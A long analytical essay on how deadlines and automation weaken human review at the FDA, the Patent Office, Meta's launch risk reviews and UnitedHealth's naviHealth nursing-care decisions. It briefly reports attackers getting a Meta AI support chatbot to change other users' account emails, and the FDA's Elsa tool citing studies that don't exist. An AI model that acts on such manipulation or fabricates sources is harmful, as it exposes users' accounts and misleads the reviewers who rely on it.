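A company can't sell a medicine in the United States until someone at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it, and it can't enforce a patent until someone at the Patent and Trademark Office grants it. Each of these decisions is a human checkpoint. Neither office has a competitor, and neither has dropped its reviews. But both set time limits for their reviewers, and they keep good enough records for researchers to estimate how those limits affect the reviews.

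### The drug review clock

Before 1992, taxpayers paid for the FDA's drug reviews, and the agency had no deadline for finishing them. Critics complained more about slow approvals than about rejections. Under that year's Prescription Drug User Fee Act, drug companies began paying fees that let the agency hire more reviewers, and in return the agency accepted deadlines.

*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) explains how the FDA's review deadlines work. The review period starts when a company submits a new drug. The FDA has six months for a priority drug, such as one for a disease with no satisfactory treatment. For other drugs it had twelve months at first and ten after 1997. It is supposed to meet the deadline for nine drugs in ten, and if it falls short it could lose tens of millions of dollars in fees that pay its staff.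 Once the agency has missed the deadline for a drug, it has much less reason to hurry, because that drug can no longer count toward the target.

The deadline is for a decision, so a rejection also meets it. The company can then do more work and apply again, which is why some approvals take much longer than the deadline. Even so, the median approval time fell from 29 months in 1987 to 17 months within two years of the law, according to *U.S. Food and Drug Administration*, a review written for emergency physicians.

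The deadlines affected when the FDA approved drugs. Carpenter and his co-authors estimated the chance that a drug still under review would win approval in a given month. For priority drugs, that chance was about eight times as high in the sixth month as in the fourth, and by the eighth month it had fallen to about a twelfth of its peak. There was no such peak before the law. Approvals of other drugs bunched in the twelfth month, then in the tenth after the deadline moved to ten months. This pattern is hard to explain without the deadlines.

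### Whether the rushed drugs were less safe

Carpenter had already published a study of the deadlines with Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn in March 2008. They counted the drugs that later left the market for safety reasons or received a new black-box warning, the most serious warning on a US drug label. This happened to 14% of the drugs approved shortly before their deadline and 3% of the others.

The FDA said it couldn't reproduce these numbers. FDA official Douglas Throckmorton also objected that the agency approves the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*. Carpenter then corrected the data, admitting that the study had left out four or five black-box warnings but arguing that the FDA's records had missed many more. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines,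 Safety Risks* gives the corrected figures as 15% of 88 drugs approved near the deadline and 5% of 226 others.

The link survived the correction, though drugs approved near the deadline now looked three times as risky as the others rather than nearly five times. The percentages represent only about 13 drugs with serious problems among those approved near the deadline and 11 among the others. If the first group had been as safe as the second, it would have had about four such drugs. The dispute is therefore about roughly nine drugs over thirteen years, and moving a few of them from one group to the other would change the result a lot.

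The 2012 paper also accounted for the disease each drug treated, how new the treatment was and how experienced the company was. It found that drugs approved in the last two months before the deadline had 3.3 times the odds of a new black-box warning and 6.9 times the odds of a safety withdrawal. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli replied in *Time Enough for Safety* that the paper still omitted obvious differences between the drugs and that its data contained clear errors. When they fixed both problems, the link was no longer statistically significant.

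Two studies from 2017 also disagree. In *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals*, Schick, Miller and colleagues used the FDA's internal records on 219 drugs and found no link between the timing of approval and later warnings or withdrawals. They worked for the FDA, as Mezher (2017) notes in *FDA Officials*, so they had better data than outsiders but also an interest in the result. Downing, Shah and colleagues, whose abstract appears in katheride's *Hot Topics*, found that drugs approved near the deadline had 1.9 times the rate of safety problems. They counted public safety notices as well as warnings and withdrawals, for a total of 123 events. The FDA team had 30 drugs with new warnings and 11 withdrawals, so it could more easily have missed a moderate effect.

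Downing and colleagues also found that drugs reviewed in under 200 days had less than half the usual rate of safety problems, so a quick review isn't a bad sign in itself. Reviewers probably finish the clear-cut drugs early and are still arguing about the doubtful ones when the deadline arrives. If so, the late approvals would look riskier even if the deadline did no harm. Carpenter and colleagues tried to account for this by comparing drugs approved just before the deadline with drugs approved at a similar point in the review before 1992, and they got similar results. This comparison helps, but drugs and safety monitoring also changed a good deal between the two periods.

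I think the deadlines certainly caused a rush and that the rush probably made some reviews worse, but nobody has established how much worse.

Carpenter and colleagues suspect that the damage happens at the end of the review, when reviewers settle the label warnings and risk-management plans. A drug that deserves approval could still reach patients without a necessary warning.

The incentives favour meeting the deadline. Everyone can see a missed deadline the next day. In the data from Downing and colleagues, the first safety problem appeared a median of 4.2 years after approval, when the reviewer might well have been working on something else.

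### The December rush

Some of the hurry is unrelated to official deadlines. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020) found that about 15% of US drug approvals come in December, compared with an average of under 8% in each of the other months. Approvals also rise before Thanksgiving in the United States and before Lunar New Year in East Asia. Regulators seem to be finishing pending work before a break.

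Drugs approved in December had about 20% more reported side effects. Popular drugs attract more reports, but the result held in US data that accounted for market size. Cohen and colleagues also found no sign that companies timed their applications for December or that the December drugs were more novel.

This counts against the idea that measured scores cause the problem. The FDA reports its output for a year that ends in September, so we would expect officials trying to raise the annual count to rush then. Some haste would probably remain even if nobody scored the reviewers. Scores may still help explain why reviewers finish pending reviews by approving drugs rather than rejecting them. The agency can point to an approval as an achievement, but nobody sees the injuries that a rejection prevented.

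Cohen and colleagues estimate 1,400 to 9,000 extra deaths a year in the United States and the European Union. Even the low figure is shaky, because it assumes the drugs caused all the extra reported deaths, and a report records only a suspicion that they did.

### What patients gain from speed

Slow reviews also cause deaths. If a drug prevents 2,000 deaths a year, approving it a year sooner saves about 2,000 people. ITIF's *Streamlining Drug Approvals Without Compromising Safety* (2025) cites the Covid-19 vaccines as an example of the benefits of quicker approval. The economist Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated that the user-fee law saved well over 100,000 years of life by giving patients earlier access to drugs, and that at most about 56,000 were lost to drugs that were later withdrawn. Both estimates depend on assumptions about how much the drugs helped, but the gain is large enough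 that a modest rise in safety problems wouldn't cancel it.

Before 1992, the FDA may also have had the opposite problem from the invoice office, with officials taking the blame for dangerous drugs but rarely for delay. Patients who die waiting for a drug usually never learn that it would have helped. The deadline made delay visible, so it may have corrected a bias toward overly long reviews.

It is hard to say whether the deadlines were an overcorrection. Most of the safety studies compare drugs approved under the deadlines with one another, so they can't show whether drugs as a whole became more dangerous. The fees also paid for more reviewers. The FDA's drug centre had 1,041 employees in 1981 and 2,395 in 2005, and a larger staff can do a careful review in less time.

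### Patent examiners who lose hours when promoted

The Patent Office offers a cleaner test, because it changes the time limit for the same examiner while the job stays much the same. An examiner spends about nineteen hours on an application, spread over several years. Much of that time is spent searching for "prior art", meaning earlier patents and publications that might show the invention isn't new or is obvious. The law presumes that the applicant deserves a patent, and an examiner who can't find and explain a reason to refuse has to grant it, so running out of time favours the applicant.

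The patent office sets the hours allowed for each review according to the field and the examiner's pay grade, and enforces them through a quota that it monitors every two weeks. Each promotion cuts the hours by roughly 10 to 15%. Apart from two hours added in 2010, the hours allowed have hardly changed since 1976.

Frakes and Wasserman (2017), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, followed about 9,000 examiners through their promotions, using more than a million applications decided between 2002 and 2012. They compared each examiner with his or her own earlier record, so naturally lenient examiners couldn't distort the result. Supervisors assign applications roughly at random within a field, so senior examiners don't get better inventions than junior ones.

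The table shows the hours for applications in artificial intelligence, one of the most complex fields, and the change in grant rates across all fields.

| Pay grade | Hours per AI application | Rise in grant rate since GS-7 | Same, allowing for years of experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| GS-7 | 45.1 | – | – |
| GS-9 | 39.5 | 3.8 points | 2.6 points |
| GS-11 | 35.1 | 7.7 points | 3.3 points |
| GS-12 | 31.6 | 11.5 points | 4.9 points |
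| GS-13 | 27.5 | 14.8 points | 6.6 points |
| GS-13, can sign some decisions | 25.3 | 16.8 points | 8.4 points |
| GS-14, can sign all decisions | 23.4 | 18.6 points | 10.3 points |

The average grant rate was 68%, so a rise of 10 to 19 points is substantial. Examiners with less time also searched less and made fewer rejections for obviousness, which take the most work. The multitask model predicts this when an employer can count finished cases more easily than careful searches. But the checkpoint didn't become a formality, since examiners still refused many applications.

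The main objection is that promotion changes more than the hours. Examiners also gain experience, and earlier work by Mark Lemley and Bhaven Sampat found that experienced examiners grant more patents, as the blog Written Description (2014) points out. From the middle of GS-13, examiners also begin to sign decisions without a senior colleague's approval, which alone could lead them to grant more patents.

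Frakes and Wasserman answer that grant rates also rise at the lower promotions, which cut review time without adding signing powers. This is a good answer, but the evidence for it is weaker than the table suggests. Among examiners they could follow from GS-7 to GS-14, grant rates had risen by only 1.7 percentage points at GS-9 and 2.6 at GS-11, too little to rule out chance. By GS-12 the rise was 6 points, still before any change in signing powers, so review time probably does matter. If the loss of a senior colleague's check explains part of the later rise, that is also a loss of human scrutiny, though it would need a different remedy.

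### Whether the extra patents were worse

A higher grant rate could mean that senior examiners had stopped refusing good inventions. To check this, Frakes and Wasserman looked at inventions that were also submitted in Europe and Japan, where the patent offices use similar standards but spend more on each application. After a promotion that cut the time an examiner had for each application, the inventions that examiner approved were less likely to receive patents from the other two offices. This suggests that some of the extra patents would have failed a more careful review.

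In later work they estimated that doubling review time would lower the overall grant rate by 19 percentage points, according to IPWatchdog's *Professors Brief Capitol Hill Staffers on Proposal to Weed Out 'Bad Patents'* (2019). That is a big extrapolation, since it matches the top of the range in their earlier study. Jotwell, a site where legal scholars review each other's work, reports that they put the extra cost at $660 million a year and the savings on patent applications and lawsuits at over $900 million.

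If those figures are right, the office is passing up a good investment. But it would have to raise the $660 million through fees, and much of the saving would go to companies that would never know they had avoided a lawsuit over a bad patent.

The patent office measures quality to some extent by checking a sample of each examiner's work for errors, including rejections the examiner should have made but didn't. However, hurried examiners cut short their search for old publications, and a checker can't easily tell that they missed one without repeating the search.

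### AI tools and faster reviews since 2025

In May 2025 the FDA announced that it had completed its first trial of generative AI for scientific reviewers, and quoted an official who said tasks that used to take three days now took minutes. In June it gave its staff a tool called Elsa, which could summarize reports of side effects and compare drug labels. The next month, employees told CNN that Elsa sometimes cited studies that didn't exist.

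Also in June 2025, the agency announced vouchers for drugs it considered national priorities, promising decisions in one to two months instead of ten to twelve. A tool that saves reviewers time could let them spend longer on doses and warnings, the work that Carpenter and colleagues think gets cut short. But if the deadline shrinks by more than the tool saves, reviewers will have less time for that work than before, and they will also have to check the tool's summaries.

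The FDA can report the shorter review times straight away, but it will take years to find out whether such reviews are as good. If safety problems keep appearing at the pace Downing and colleagues measured, half of the affected drugs approved in late 2025 won't show their first problem until about 2030.

The Patent Office began a trial in October 2025 in which an AI tool searches for prior art before the examiner starts and sends the applicant a list of up to ten documents. This could help with searching, which examiners cut when they are short of time, provided the office doesn't respond by cutting their hours again. Researchers could test it by checking whether patents granted after an AI search do better in Europe and Japan than other patents. They would have to allow for applicants choosing to join the trial, since those who volunteer may already expect to pass the search.

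## Meta's replacement of human risk reviewers

The FDA and the Patent Office kept their reviewers but limited their time. Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, went further and gave software much of the work of the people who checked new features before launch. Outsiders know about the change from leaked plans and Meta's announcements, which don't match exactly.

### What the reviewers could stop

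Privacy reviewers at Meta asked how a new feature would use people's data, while integrity reviewers asked whether it might spread things like violent content or falsehoods. According to NPR's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy* (2025), people did almost all of this work until 2025, and an update couldn't go out to users without the reviewers' approval.

Meta's *Privacy Progress Update* describes how the company's privacy reviews worked in about 2024. A team of experts from several departments assessed each project and decided what had to change before launch. If the product team disagreed, the dispute went to senior leaders and, if necessary, to the chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, who could overrule the reviewers. Meta reviewed about 1,400 products, features and data practices a month, and had already begun to save time by reusing decisions about similar projects.

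The privacy reviews also had a legal basis. In 2012 Facebook (now Meta) settled with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, over its handling of personal information. In July 2019 the FTC (2019) alleged that Facebook had broken that agreement, for example by sharing the data of users' friends with outside apps. It also alleged that Facebook had asked for phone numbers for a security feature and used them for advertising without telling users, which a good review should catch. Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion and follow a stricter order for twenty years.

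The FTC's *Order Modifying Prior Decision and Order* (2020) requires Meta to conduct a privacy review before it introduces any new or modified product. For riskier products, such as those aimed at minors or using health data, Meta must also write down the risks and explain why it rejected any other safeguards it knew of. Zuckerberg and Meta's compliance officers must personally certify that the company is following the required privacy program, and a false certification can bring civil and criminal penalties.

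The settlement intentionally added friction through oversight. According to the law firm Kelley Drye, it allowed launches with new privacy risks but slowed them down and opened them to deliberative review. The threat of penalties also made more of the reviews' benefit visible.

However, the order's clause on product reviews doesn't require a person to do them. For outside apps that use Facebook's data, the order requires monitoring that includes "ongoing manual reviews and automated scans", but for Facebook's own products it requires only "a privacy review". It also requires the company to adjust its privacy program when more efficient technology becomes available. Meta could therefore automate many privacy reviews without obviously breaking the order. The integrity reviews had even less protection, because the order uses "integrity" to mean keeping data free from corruption and doesn't require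 reviews for harmful content.

### From approval by default to review on request

Meta reduced the reviewers' authority before news of the automation came out. In February 2025, The Information's *Meta Curbs Privacy Teams' Sway Over Product Releases* reported, citing an internal post, that privacy teams would have less power to delay launches and that product teams would have the final say over which privacy risks were acceptable. Executives said the reviews had slowed launches.

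On May 31, NPR reported from internal documents that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its risk assessments. A product team would fill in a questionnaire about its project and, in most cases, get an "instant decision" from an AI system listing the project's risks and requirements. The team itself would then confirm that it had met the requirements. People would still review some projects, such as those that involved new kinds of risk or where the team wanted more feedback, but the product team would decide whether to request a human review. One employee said the rollout had been speeding up through April and May.

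Suppose an Instagram team wants to suggest friends from the contacts on a user's phone. Under the old process, the team would need approval from privacy experts, who might notice that the feature could reveal a therapist's patients to one another. Under the process NPR describes, the team would answer questions about the data it collects, get a list of requirements and launch after confirming that it met them. If none of the questions covered therapists and nobody on the team thought of them, the feature could launch without an expert seeing it.

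The default matters because reviewers are busy and teams are in a hurry. A project that no expert had reviewed previously could not launch, but now it launches unless someone requests a review, and the people who can request one are those who want to launch.

The person who approves the launch belongs to the team whose work is under review. One could argue that this is still a human checkpoint, but in the invoice office it would be like letting the clerk who prepared the payment also provide the second signature.

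The documents also showed that Meta was considering automated reviews for AI safety, risks to young people and integrity. Users in the European Union might keep more of the old protection, because Meta's Irish headquarters would still make decisions about EU products and data, according to an internal announcement. This fits the idea that checks last longer where the law makes their benefits harder to ignore, but the announcement doesn't show how many European reviews are still done by people.

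### Meta's reply and the objections

Meta told NPR that it was automating only "low-risk decisions" and still used human expertise for "novel and complex issues". It also said it audited the automated decisions on projects that no person had assessed. CPO Magazine reported that Rob Sherman, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, replied in June that the tool identifies which requirements apply and doesn't make decisions about risk.

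Sherman's reply should reassure people who worry about an AI system deciding what is safe. But if the system doesn't decide, more of the decision falls to the product team, which worried Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022. Krieger told NPR that most product managers and engineers aren't privacy experts and that Meta doesn't mainly evaluate them on privacy. Krieger also said some earlier self-assessments had become "box-checking exercises" that missed significant risks.

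NPR reported that Meta evaluates product teams partly on how quickly they launch. Meta says privacy is also a core component of engineers' performance evaluations. As with the caseworker who closes and checks files, the effect depends on how much each one counts in the evaluation.

One former executive expected Meta to prevent fewer harms before they reached the public. Another former employee called the faster process almost "self-defeating", because outsiders scrutinize each new Meta product and regularly find problems that the company should have taken more seriously. This suggests that Meta suffers some of the harm itself, but perhaps too late to affect the team that launched the product.

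The privacy group EPIC objected that AI can't accurately assess risks that depend on how people and technology interact. This objection is reasonable for a new kind of product but much weaker for a routine question, such as whether a feature deletes data on time. Software can check that every time, including while engineers are still writing the code.

Meta has a good case for automating routine work. Michel Protti, Meta's chief compliance and privacy officer for product, writes in *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review* (2026) that experts often spent hours gathering information and filling in standard forms just to start a review. Krieger also thought automation could streamline the process, as long as Meta didn't push it too far. Anthropic found in a test of permission prompts that automated checks can outperform tired people.

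Meta's defence depends on sorting projects correctly, because someone has to recognize that a project is risky before an expert can review it. If Meta handles 1,800 projects a month, automates 90% of them and wrongly treats one in a hundred of those as low-risk, about 194 risky projects a year would launch without expert review. A later audit of a random one in twenty projects would include only about ten of these. The error rate and the audit rate are invented, but they show how a system that sorts 99% of its cases correctly can still miss many risky projects at Meta's size.

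### What Meta has confirmed since

In October 2025 Meta cut jobs in its risk organization. *Meta Lays Off Risk Employees As Technology Takes Over Jobs* (Shibu, 2025) notes that the company didn't give a number, but *More than 100 risk team employees let go amid AI push* (The Week, 2025) relays a New York Times report of more than 100. Protti told staff that replacing "bespoke, manual reviews" with a more consistent and automated process had made compliance more accurate and reliable. According to the same report, AI would review low-risk updates, which people would audit later, and people would still review high-risk or novel products.

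Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams* suggests that the cuts included teams doing work for the FTC settlement. The cuts also make the replacement of human reviewers harder to reverse, since Meta would have to rebuild those teams.

Protti's March 2026 article is the clearest public confirmation. Protti writes that in most cases AI does a "first pass", experts double-check for accuracy, and the goal is for manual processes to be "the fallback — not the default". This supports NPR's account of the general direction, but Protti doesn't confirm the 90% figure, or say who makes the final decision on a launch or whether the experts double-check before or after it. An audit after launch can improve the next decision, but it doesn't stop the product from reaching users, so it isn't a human checkpoint.

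Meta also changed its public description of the process. The newer version of Meta's *Privacy progress update* omits the earlier passage about a team of experts deciding what must change before launch and the figure of more than 3,000 people working mainly on privacy. It describes hundreds of reusable requirements that product teams can apply themselves. Senior experts handle important decisions about products that these requirements may not cover, such as some AI features, and Meta then turns their decisions into new requirements. Meta now reviews about 1,800 products, features and data practices a month, up from 1,400, though the newer figure may cover a broader range of reviews.

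Turning experts' decisions into rules uses their time efficiently. If an expert works out how a camera feature should handle strangers' faces, a hundred later teams can follow the answer. But a later feature may look similar on a questionnaire and differ in a way that matters, and an expert who never sees the feature can't point out the difference.

Executives chose the change because they wanted faster launches. NPR also reported that Meta faced growing competition from TikTok, OpenAI and Snap, so the case can't show that measuring speed would have had the same effect without rivals. It does show how an institution can keep a legally required review while removing people from most of it.

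### Who could tell whether harm rose or fell

Protti writes that the results of the new program are "clear", but gives no error rates or figures on harm. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) does include some measures of harmful content. The share of violent and graphic content on Facebook fell from about 0.2% to 0.15%, while nudity and sexual activity on Instagram appeared to rise from under 0.07% to about 0.1%. Meta attributes the fall to changes in its detection technology and the rise to changes in how reviewers label samples. Neither change is strong evidence about the quality of launch reviews.

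Android Authority's *Hackers used Meta AI to expose over 34,000 Instagram accounts* (June 2026) described how attackers got an AI support chatbot to change the email addresses on other people's accounts. Outsiders don't know how Meta reviewed the chatbot, so they can't tell whether the new review process was to blame.

Meta could run a much better test with its own records. It could take a few hundred projects from before 2025, including some that experts had changed or rejected, and have staff who don't know the outcomes fill in the new questionnaire for each one. It could then count how many of the known problems the system flags and how many harmless projects it holds up. To cover new products, Meta could also send experts a random 5% of the projects it considers low-risk before launch and record any problems they find that the system missed.

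The FTC's order requires Meta to give its independent assessor a list of all its privacy decisions every quarter, and the FTC can ask for a copy. These lists could show whether Meta now rejects fewer projects or attaches fewer conditions to those it approves. A drop in either would be ambiguous, though, because engineers might be fixing more problems before the formal decision.

Meta must also report privacy incidents to the assessor and the FTC within 30 days, but the order defines these as cases in which an outside party misuses the data of at least 500 users in violation of Meta's platform terms. A Meta feature that worked as designed but exposed people's data in a way they didn't expect might never appear in these reports.

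The assessor's report may be the best evidence. The assessor reports every two years and must rely mainly on independent evidence rather than management's assurances. If Meta changes a safeguard during that period, the assessor must judge the new version separately. Under the order's timetable, the period covering most of the 2025 changes should end around spring 2027, and the FTC would receive the report within about ten weeks. The assessor examines the privacy program, so even a thorough report might reveal little about whether automated integrity reviews let more harmful features through, and Meta holds most of the evidence on that.

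## UnitedHealth staff targets tied to an algorithm's predictions

Meta took experts out of most of its reviews. An institution can also keep all its reviewers but penalize them in performance appraisals for disagreeing with a computer. A person then still signs every decision but may no longer provide a real check. In a well-documented example from 2023, naviHealth, a subsidiary of the US health insurer UnitedHealth Group, set staff a target for how closely the length of their patients' nursing home stays matched an algorithm's predictions.

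### What nH Predict estimates and who could overrule it

Older Americans can get health coverage from the government's traditional Medicare program or from a private Medicare Advantage plan. The government pays the private insurer a fixed amount per member, so the insurer saves money when members use less care. One expensive kind of care is rehabilitation in a skilled nursing facility after a hospital stay, for instance to learn to walk again after a broken hip. Traditional Medicare typically covers up to 100 days of it.

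The algorithm, nH Predict, estimates how many of those days a patient will need. Ross and Herman (2023) describe how it works in *Finalist*, a collection of their articles for the health news site STAT. A case manager enters the patient's diagnosis and answers questions such as how much trouble the patient has eating with a spoon. The software compares the patient with similar people in a database of six million, then estimates a length of stay, such as 16.6 days, and sets a target discharge date. NaviHealth managed this kind of care for UnitedHealth's own plans, its rival Humana and many regional insurers, which together covered more than 15 million people.

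Two people were supposed to use their own judgement. The case manager, often a therapist or nurse, could recommend a longer stay. One of naviHealth's doctors then decided whether to stop paying. This decision was the human checkpoint, because naviHealth couldn't refuse further payment without it. A patient who disagreed could appeal to an outside contractor.

UnitedHealth says nH Predict is a guide for families and care providers and doesn't make coverage decisions. According to the company, its medical directors make any decision to refuse payment, using Medicare's criteria.

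There are good reasons to want such a guide. Nursing homes have often earned more by keeping patients longer, and some billed Medicare for care that patients didn't need. Most patients would also rather be at home, where they are less likely to catch an infection. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Refusal of Recovery* (2024) cites research in which Medicare Advantage patients received less care after hospital and did as well as other patients or better, though the data mostly date from 2018 or earlier. So a shorter stay isn't necessarily harmful. Several former naviHealth employees told STAT that they had found the algorithm useful but objected to how managers applied it.

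### The 1% target

According to internal documents that STAT obtained, naviHealth's 2022 goal for case managers was to keep stays within 3% of the days the algorithm predicted. The company lowered the margin to less than 1% for 2023. The target applied to a case manager's patients as a group. If the algorithm predicted a total of 100 days for ten patients, the case manager would meet the 2023 target if their stays totaled fewer than 101 days, so one patient could stay longer if another left early.

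The targets leave very little room for exceptions. One case manager had 27 patients and had recently had as many as 40. If the algorithm predicted 17 days for each of the 27, or 459 days in all, the 2022 target would allow nearly 14 extra days and the 2023 target fewer than five. A group representing nursing homes told the Senate about a patient whose prescription for intravenous medicine ran 16 days past the predicted stay of 13.2 days. Those 16 days are more than three times what the 2023 target would allow for all 27 patients combined.

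Long and short stays should partly cancel out, but much more so across a whole company's patients than across one case manager's. Suppose the predictions are right on average, and patients' actual needs vary around them with a standard deviation of eight days. A case manager who handles 500 patients a year and gets each of them exactly the days they need would still miss the 1% target by chance about 32% of the time, and the 3% target about 8% of the time. Across 100,000 patients, chance alone would almost never cause a miss, so a company-wide overrun of more than 1% would point to another cause.

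NaviHealth said the target used company-wide data, and that it didn't apply the target to individual patients or judge employees by it alone. But the documents included the target in a case manager's performance goals, and a staff presentation showed case managers' monthly results against it. Former employees told STAT they could be disciplined or fired for missing the target, even when Medicare's rules justified the extra days.

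The company fired one of them, Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist, in spring 2023. Lynch said the reasons included the length-of-stay target and late paperwork, which she blamed on her caseload, so her case can't show that the company fired anyone over the target alone. The other former case managers STAT interviewed for that story were anonymous, so the documents are the strongest evidence.

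The 2023 target also counted "short stays", including those that ended because the patient soon went back to hospital. If a patient with a predicted stay of 17 days returned to hospital after five, the case manager apparently gained 12 days to use on other patients. Unless another measure offset this, the patient's return to hospital improved the case manager's score.

### Why disagreeing cost more than agreeing

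Case managers had little to explain if they accepted the predicted date, but if they wanted more time, they had to argue for it to a doctor and then explain the extra days to a supervisor. Former employees said managers asked whether staff who repeatedly sought more time needed retraining.

The extra effort often achieved nothing, because doctors turned down most requests, according to the case managers STAT interviewed. Suppose a request takes an hour to prepare and succeeds one time in five. Each success then takes five hours of work on average. naviHealth's target also counted the result of a successful objection against the case manager who made it, which is harsher than the earlier caseworker example, where careful work went unrewarded.

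The case managers who spoke to STAT distrusted many of the predictions, but the target gave them a reason to follow the predictions anyway. This therefore isn't automation bias, and training the case managers to be more sceptical would have made little difference.

The target also weakens the doctor's review, even if it doesn't apply to the doctor. A doctor who has never met the patient depends on the file the case manager put together. If the case manager has stopped arguing for more time, the doctor may read every page and find no reason to object.

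Some evidence suggests doctors didn't always read the file. In 2021, employees complained that one doctor kept overruling their recommendations, including for patients who still needed intravenous antibiotics. A supervisor replied that the doctor "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". A senior manager at naviHealth said the company wasn't aware of these complaints and that it trained its doctors to read all the documents. A complaint about one doctor is weak evidence about the others, and many of the doctors' refusals may have been correct.

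Medicare told insurers that from 2024 they couldn't end a patient's care based on a prediction alone, and that a qualified clinician had to reassess the patient first. This guarantees that a person makes the decision, but naviHealth could say it already met that standard. The rule does much less to change how the company appraises the staff who prepare the decision.

### Appeals as a performance problem

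Appeals could have corrected some of this, because they make wrongful refusals visible. But an appeal added several days to a stay, and naviHealth tracked appeals for each case manager. Lynch recalled a supervisor saying, "Your appeals are high." In 2023 another supervisor showed staff that appeals had added tens of thousands of days to stays in a few months. NaviHealth said it asked patients why they had appealed so that it could improve its service.

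Patients who won an appeal sometimes gained only a few days. A former case manager said a supervisor told her to request new medical records immediately after a patient won, so that the company could start another review. The company replied that a patient's situation can change, for instance when someone installs a wheelchair ramp at home, and that it sometimes disagrees with the contractor's ruling.

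UnitedHealthcare, the group's insurance arm, was also looking for ways to reduce appeals. In December 2022 and January 2023, employees discussed using machine learning to flag cases that patients were likely to appeal. Their stated aim was to make the correct decision earlier. The Senate investigators suspected that the company would instead correct the refusals people were likely to challenge, rather than wrongful refusals in general. If they were right, cases would be reviewed less carefully when patients were too ill to appeal and had no one to do it for them.

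In November 2023, shortly before federal audits began, NaviHealth restored some discretion to its frontline staff. Before then, staff had to send certain requests for admission to a doctor, including most of those from people who already lived in nursing homes. Employees said the doctors usually refused these requests. The change let frontline staff approve more of them themselves. The company said it came from an internal review and had nothing to do with the scrutiny.

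The extra doctor's review was also a human checkpoint, but it made care harder to approve, so removing it probably helped patients.

### What the Senate figures can show

The subcommittee's Democratic majority staff published their report in October 2024, using data from three large insurers. UnitedHealthcare initially refused 8.7% of requests for care in facilities after a hospital stay in 2019 and 22.7% in 2022. The report lists the increase as 172%, but those two rates give about 161%. The company's refusal rate for all kinds of care rose only from 7.3% to 7.6% over the same period.

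The table breaks down the initial refusals by type of facility.

| Insurer and facility | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnitedHealthcare, skilled nursing | 1.4% | 4.1% | 7.3% | 12.6% |
| UnitedHealthcare, inpatient rehabilitation | 43.6% | 41.8% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| UnitedHealthcare, long-term acute care hospital | 53.7% | 50.9% | 69.2% | 83.7% |
| Humana, skilled nursing | 7.1% | 4.5% | 4.9% | 6.3% |
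| CVS, skilled nursing | 18.8% | 19.0% | 18.0% | 19.7% |

These figures cover requests for admission, though people often cite them as evidence against nH Predict. The staff target concerned how long patients stayed after admission, so a case manager could have missed it badly without changing any number in the table. The figures also end in 2022, before the 1% target.

These figures also don't isolate the algorithm's effect. UnitedHealth says naviHealth doesn't use nH Predict for inpatient rehabilitation or long-term acute care hospitals, yet refusals rose sharply there too. Multiplying the refusal rates by the number of requests suggests that UnitedHealthcare refused about 52,000 more requests in 2022 than in 2019, and that about 40% of the increase came from those two kinds of facility. If the company is right about where it used the algorithm, something else must explain much of the rise.

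Humana's refusals for skilled nursing fell slightly, even though it had worked with naviHealth since 2017. So hiring naviHealth didn't automatically raise refusals, though naviHealth may have handled only some of Humana's requests. CVS refused a larger share of skilled nursing requests than UnitedHealthcare in every year.

It is also unclear whether the algorithm had any part in admissions. A naviHealth presentation from January 2022 described a coordinator completing nH Predict "to determine optimal" placement while the patient was still in hospital. UnitedHealthcare told the investigators that the document was wrong if it implied that the algorithm decided admissions. Two current or former employees told STAT that staff had used the algorithm to screen admission requests until summer 2023.

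In 2021 a UnitedHealthcare committee considered software that approved some requests automatically and sent the others to staff. Tests showed faster handling and more refusals. In its minutes, the committee attributed the additional refusals to evidence that the original reviewers had missed. Some of those refusals may therefore have been correct, but nobody outside the company can check that explanation without the case files.

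### The lawsuit

Patients and families of deceased patients sued UnitedHealth in a Minnesota federal court in November 2023 (*Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*). In their *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), the plaintiffs allege that the company used nH Predict in place of doctors and disciplined employees who departed from its predictions. They cite STAT for the 1% target, so the complaint isn't independent evidence of it. UnitedHealth told Healthcare Dive that the suit had no merit.

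The plaintiffs also allege that the company knew the algorithm had a 90% error rate. Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New*, noted that the figure was still circulating as breaking news in September 2026. The figure comes from the plaintiffs' claim that over 90% of refusals "are reversed" on appeal. But people are more likely to appeal when they have a strong case. The plaintiffs themselves say only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal, although they took that number from a study of a different kind of insurance. If both figures were right, 10,000 refusals would lead to 20 appeals and 18 reversals, and we wouldn't know how many of the other 9,980 refusals were wrong.

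KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post-Acute Care* notes that losing before an independent reviewer can lower a plan's public quality rating, so an insurer may also reverse a refusal to avoid that review. A sample of all refusals is a better guide to the error rate. The US health department's inspector general examined such a sample from 2019, covering several insurers and many kinds of care, and found that 13% of the refused requests should have been approved.

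On February 13, 2025, the judge dismissed several claims because federal law overrides them, but let the claims for breach of contract and breach of the implied duty of good faith proceed. UnitedHealthcare's plan documents told members that clinical staff and physicians would decide members' insurance claims. The plaintiffs say the company broke this promise by using AI.

On March 9, the US District Court for the District of Minnesota ruled on what UnitedHealth had to disclose (*Order*, 2026). The company had produced appraisal documents for the doctors involved in skilled nursing claims, and the plaintiffs wanted those for case managers too. The court ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents on evaluations, pay and discipline for both groups, going back to November 2017. It also required documents about the expected savings from buying naviHealth and about the work of the company's AI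 Review Board. It refused to order disclosure of the algorithm's source code and data, and did not yet decide whether nH Predict makes coverage decisions.

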